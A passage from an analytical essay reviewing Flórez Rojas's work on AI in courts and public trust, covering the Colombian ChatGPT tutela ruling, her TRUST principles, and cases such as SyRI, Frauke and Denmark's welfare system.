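They also warn about what could happen if courts adopted AI widely. Lawyers who learned how a court's model interpreted words could write their claims to suit it, which would favour clients who could pay for such expertise. Staff might spend the time they saved on checking the output. A private foreign company that built the model might put profit before impartiality, and the public might not hold it responsible for errors. The points about unequal access and private companies remain the most relevant, because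 they would apply even to a model that never invented a case.

On 2 August 2024 the Court ruled that the judge had not breached due process. In his ruling he had set out his position, the constitutional rules, the relevant precedent and the solution before he used ChatGPT, so the software had not replaced him. He had also protected the boy's privacy by keeping personal data out of his questions. But he had not fully met the Court's standards of transparency and responsibility.

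This reasoning relies heavily on the order of the ruling's text, but a judge can consult a chatbot first and then write the ruling in any order. The Court also had the judge's statement that he had decided before asking the chatbot, which nobody else could easily confirm. One of his questions, whether judges should grant a tutela in such cases, was very close to the one he had to decide.

The Court set out twelve principles for judges who use AI, including transparency, verification, human control and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. Judges may use it for administration and for correcting or summarising texts, but not for weighing evidence or deciding the case. The Court gave the judiciary's governing council four months to publish guidelines and told it to send the judgment to every court in the country. The council produced a plain-language guide to the judgment (Consejo Superior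 de la Judicatura, 2024), and guidelines on AI followed, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

Several of the twelve principles resemble what Flórez Rojas and Gutiérrez had recommended, such as choosing suitable tools and preventing risks. But other participants gave similar advice, and the Court did not rule out free chatbots, so it is hard to tell how much the two influenced it. Some evidence supported their call for training. An association of judges and prosecutors in Antioquia surveyed 70 members and reported that eight had used AI tools, three had received training, and 31 thought the tools affected judges' independence.

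### From legitimacy to public trust

Later in 2024, Flórez Rojas published a case note comparing the Colombian case with one in which a Dutch judge had used ChatGPT. *Algocracy in the Judiciary* (2025), the article from her accountability project, uses both cases in a broader argument about AI and public trust in the courts.

Flórez Rojas starts from the philosopher John Danaher's 2016 use of "algocracy", a word coined by the sociologist A. Aneesh, to describe algorithms taking over public decision-making. Danaher feared that public decisions would lose legitimacy if algorithms structured them in ways that ordinary people could neither understand nor take part in. He did not mean that computers would seize power for themselves. A society could reject such systems, but it would give up some efficiency or consistency. It could also accept them and try to limit the damage. She reads Danaher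 as saying that neither response fully solves the problem without sacrificing something valuable.

Flórez Rojas asks whether people will accept rule by algorithm, whereas Danaher asks whether it is justified. Suppose a court orders a tenant to leave a flat. The order is legitimate if the court had the authority to make it and used that authority properly. The tenant trusts the court if she accepts the order without being able to check every step herself. If a program that nobody can explain helped produce the order, she can check even less and has to rely more on trust, even though she has less reason to trust the court.

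Following the political scientist Russell Hardin, Flórez Rojas also distinguishes trust, which is people's willingness to make themselves vulnerable to a court, from trustworthiness, which is the court's capacity to deserve that trust. A court deserves trust if it knows the law, applies it impartially and acts for the public good. People can still dislike a fair court or like a biased one that favours them.

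This distinction is a problem for her focus on trust. If a court uses a biased program and nobody finds out, public trust stays high. A court that cared only about trust would then have a reason to keep quiet. She guards against this by insisting that trust complements the legal standards of legitimacy and does not replace them. In practice, her article is mostly about trustworthiness, because the reforms she proposes are mainly ways for courts to deserve trust.

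### Eight systems on three levels

She divides public trust into three levels. Individual trust is a person's confidence in how a court handles their own case. Institutional trust is confidence that the courts as a body are consistent and impartial. Societal trust is the public's confidence that legal institutions uphold shared values such as equality. She assigns eight examples to these levels.

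| System | What it does or did | User | Level of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Colombia | Answered legal questions | Judge | Individual |
| ChatGPT, Netherlands | Supplied factual estimates | Judge | Individual |
| EXPERTIUS, Mexico | Advises on pension claims | Judges and clerks | Institutional |
| BASS, Australia | Supports bail decisions | Courts | Institutional |
| Frauke and OLGA, Germany | Group similar cases, suggest settlements | Courts | Institutional |
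| SyRI, Netherlands | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Government | Societal |
| Udbetaling Danmark, Denmark | Flags possible welfare fraud | Welfare authority | Societal |
| Gotham, Germany | Analyses police data | Police | Societal |

The Dutch ChatGPT case supports her argument about individual trust well. A judge in Gelderland, deciding a dispute between two homeowners, asked ChatGPT for the average lifespan of solar panels and the current price of electricity. The ruling caused widespread debate, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Unlike the judge in Cartagena, the Dutch judge did not publish the questions or the answers. A homeowner who thought the panels would last ten years longer could have asked a human expert where the estimate came from, but had nobody to ask about ChatGPT's estimate.

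The societal examples are a weaker basis for claims about courts, because no court used any of the three systems to decide cases. Government agencies and police forces used them, and courts mainly restrained that use. A Dutch court stopped SyRI, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the police's data analysis in 2023. Someone who followed those cases might well trust judges more. The examples are reasonable warnings of what could happen if courts bought similar software, but they are not evidence that AI has damaged trust in the judiciary.

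She describes BASS as a bail tool from the Judicial Commission of New South Wales, but the government page she cites is about the Bail and Accommodation Support Service, which belongs to the state's youth justice agency. She may have merged two different schemes.

### The TRUST principles

She proposes five principles for courts that use AI, abbreviated as TRUST: transparency, responsibility, understanding, social justice and trustworthy oversight. She says courts should disclose what a tool does and how it affects decisions. A human should make the final decision and answer for it. Judges and the public should learn enough about AI to question its results. Courts should check whether a tool harms disadvantaged groups, and involve those groups in its design. Independent bodies should audit the tools and be able to intervene.

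Frauke and OLGA, which she considers helpful, assist German courts with large numbers of similar claims. If thousands of passengers sued an airline over delayed flights, software could sort their claims and suggest settlements. Transparency would require the court to tell passengers that software had grouped their claims, and by what features. The responsibility principle would require that a judge be able to remove an unusual claim from its group. The judge would need to understand what the software overlooks, such as a disabled passenger whom the airline left without help. For social justice, the court could compare the offers made to passengers with and without lawyers. An outside auditor could check a sample of the cases for mistakes.

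Flórez Rojas thinks such tools carry little risk if this oversight continues, and points out that nobody has to accept a settlement. Her argument is mostly convincing, but a passenger without a lawyer may read a figure from the court as a forecast of the judgment and see no point in refusing it. Frauke's full name, the Frankfurt Electronic Judgment Configurator, suggests that it also helps with judgments, and judges could come to accept its standard wording without much thought.

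SyRI fails on every principle. It combined data from different government bodies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Those people could not contest the results because they could not find out how the model worked, and officials could not properly explain flags they did not understand. The government used SyRI in poorer districts, where mistakes would affect people with little money to challenge them. A court intervened only in February 2020, years after its introduction.

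The Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because nobody could adequately check how the system worked. Flórez Rojas describes the ruling too broadly when she writes that the court found SyRI unconstitutional and cited discriminatory targeting of low-income communities. Dutch courts cannot review acts of parliament against the Constitution, and the judges recognised a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The ruling therefore supports her transparency principle more directly than her social justice principle.

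She also describes SyRI as having complete decision-making authority, but it produced risk reports, and officials then decided whom to investigate. It is therefore a better example of automation bias than of a machine that decides alone.

The fifth principle is "timely oversight" in the article's introduction and "trustworthy oversight" from then on. The difference matters because an auditor can be independent and thorough but still report too late. The Constitutional Court reviewed the Cartagena ruling carefully, but its judgment came eighteen months afterwards. If using ChatGPT had led the judge to deny the boy his therapies, he would have gone without them all that time. Courts need oversight to be both timely and trustworthy. The word "trustworthy" alone is also vague about what an auditor must do.

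### The missing measurements

Flórez Rojas writes that her findings show that trust erodes when systems are opaque, delegate decisions without control or inherit biased data. She bases this on her interpretation of laws, rulings and reports, and does not compare trust before and after a court adopted any of the eight systems, so her conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis.

The survey she quotes places Denmark among the European countries with the most trust in their justice systems, at 83%, yet Denmark's welfare system is one of her main examples of lost trust. These can both be true because the survey came before Amnesty International published its criticism of the welfare system in 2024. A later survey could show whether that criticism affected trust in the courts.

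Elsewhere in the article she uses the same Danish system as an example of high trust combined with low expertise. She probably means that the people running it trusted it too much. But officials' trust in software is different from the public's trust in courts, and one can rise while the other falls. For example, if Danish officials became more sceptical of their software, the public might have better reason to trust the officials.

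Her transparency principle faces a similar difficulty. Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, describes the common claim that transparency fosters trust in AI as largely an a priori assumption. The Cartagena case gives some reason to doubt the claim, since the judge published his exchange with ChatGPT and drew criticism. Courts should still disclose their use of AI because a party cannot challenge a tool it doesn't know about, which is a better argument for transparency than the claim that it builds trust.

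Courts could also apply judges' duty to give reasons for their rulings, a standard that does not depend on public opinion. *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (Hendrickx, 2024) examines generative AI in relation to this duty. An appeal court can apply the duty by reading the judgment, but it might miss cases where the reasons look sound and the judge took them from a chatbot without really considering the alternatives. Flórez Rojas's questions about how a judge chose and checked a tool would help to uncover such cases.

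### AI as the judge's assistant

Flórez Rojas presented a shorter version of her argument for a general audience in *When Justice Becomes Code*, a Cambridge University Press post. She writes that AI can and should help courts, for instance by reducing backlogs or making decisions more consistent, but that it must be "always subordinate to human judgment". She takes a harder line earlier in the post, where she says that AI's interference in judicial decisions breaches people's expectation that a human judge will consider their case carefully. The two statements are consistent only if the interference she objects to is AI taking over the judge's reasoning, not AI looking up precedents or correcting a draft.

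She also contributed to Spanish-language media pieces on whether justice can remain fair with algorithms and on AI in Colombia's courts, and to a piece about a Colombian judge who held a hearing in the metaverse.

The benefits she hopes for are plausible. A first-person account from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025) describes how AI was used for research and analysis at the JEP, the court Colombia created to deal with crimes from its armed conflict. The writer, who helped draft rulings for its appeals chamber, says a difficult case that used to take about a year took roughly four months with AI, and that the rulings also improved. This is one person's estimate of their own work, but the account describes the kind of assistance Flórez Rojas supports, in which AI does not suggest the outcome.

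Outsiders find it harder to tell whether AI has remained subordinate, because a judge who signs whatever the software drafts is still legally in charge. Courts could ask judges to record a provisional view before consulting a tool, and to note afterwards what they changed and why. In Cartagena, such a record would have given the Constitutional Court stronger evidence than the order of the paragraphs and the judge's own word.
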